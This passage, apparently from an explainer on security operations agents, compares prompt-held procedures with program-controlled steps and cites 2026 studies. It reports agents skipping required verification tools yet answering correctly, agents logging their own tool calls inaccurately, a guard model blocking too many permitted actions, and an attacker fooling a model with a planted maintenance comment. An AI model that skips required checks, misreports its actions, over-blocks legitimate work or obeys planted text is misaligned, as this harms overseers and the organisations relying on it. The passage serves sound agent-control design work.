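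A simpler option would be to put the written procedure in the agent's prompt and trust the agent to follow it. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared this with software that reveals the procedure one step at a time, in 15,475 trials on business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and checking corporate customers. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the four models used at least half of the expected tools in 76% to 95% of trials. When the steps were revealed one at a time, they did so in 95% to 99%.

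A model could reach the right answer without following the procedure. In the corporate customer checks, 31% to 49% of correct answers came from runs in which the model had the whole procedure but used none of the required verification tools. In a SOC, an agent might correctly isolate a machine without checking who was using it, and the outcome would look fine until a case where that check should have changed the decision.

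Revealing one step at a time lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three larger models, and the cost was two to three times higher. Accuracy backed by tool use fell by 22 points on a video classification procedure with many branches, where the models needed to look ahead. The gain in compliance also depends on the measure. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs that used every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse when shown one step at a time.

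Letting a program choose each step may help most when a tool fails. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) scored customer support agents on whether they made exactly the required tool calls, in order and with the right inputs. GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the whole procedure in its prompt and 0.717 when a program chose each next step. When a tool failed, the gap more than doubled (0.511 against 0.857). The models are old, but lookups also fail during incident response, sometimes because the attacker has disabled them.

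The program itself has to keep track of the current step and branch. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned bank procedures into program-like text and showed the model only the current part. The model had to report each step and branch, and nothing stopped it from acting out of order. Compared with showing the whole program, this method raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's task pass rate from 86.4% to 92.8% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 75.2% to 48.8%.

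A second model isn't a good substitute for code either. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), agents completed 90% of permitted customer service tasks when code enforced the procedure, 64% when the procedure was only in the prompt, and 24% when a second model judged each call. The last figure was low because the second model blocked too much. A similar guard in a SOC could block most of the SOC's own containment actions.

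Having a program control the steps also makes the logs more accurate. In *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents*, Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues (2026) had agents control simulated room lighting and log their own tool calls. The number of sensor readings in the agents' logs was off by an average of 35 in one setup and 106 in another. When a process engine ran the steps and kept the log, the counts matched exactly.

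The judgments can still be wrong. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly classified 96 of 100 alerts as real or false in one data set and 31 of 35 in another, where it missed one of five real attacks. Today's models probably do better. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) found that models gave more accurate verdicts inside a partly fixed workflow than the same models gave without one, so program control may improve the judgments as well as the order of steps.

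### The finance workstation under each arrangement

Under the Azure method, the result depends on whether the system recognizes the finance incident as new. The system may have handled hundreds of alerts like this one, in which a workstation contacts a known attacker's server. Because it sends each incident to the cheapest type of playbook available for that pattern, it would probably run a deterministic workflow with the same gap as the original playbook. The SOC could prevent this with an entry condition that sends any incident involving an administrator account to the agent. The agent might then propose response A or B, and a person would have to approve the changes.

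If a model chooses the playbook, the SOC might give it one for infected workstations and another for stolen administrator accounts. The second would disable the account and then end its sessions, an order people had already reviewed. But the alert doesn't include the domain controller, so the software would have to look up the account's sessions before the model chose. If nobody had written the second playbook, the model could only pick the wrong one or escalate the alert.

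If a program controlled the response, it would isolate FIN-22, list every open session of adm-07 and find the one on the domain controller. It would then ask the model to classify the commands in that session as "attack", "maintenance" or "unclear". For "attack" or "unclear", the program would disable the account, end its sessions and page an engineer. For "maintenance", it would page the administrator and disable the account if nobody answered within ten minutes.

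A manager could read and approve both branches beforehand, but nobody could be sure which would run. The program's author would still have to know that open sessions matter, perhaps from the log of an agent that checked them in an earlier incident. If the attacker fooled the model with a planted comment about scheduled maintenance and the administrator slept through the page, adm-07 would stay enabled for ten more minutes instead of all night.
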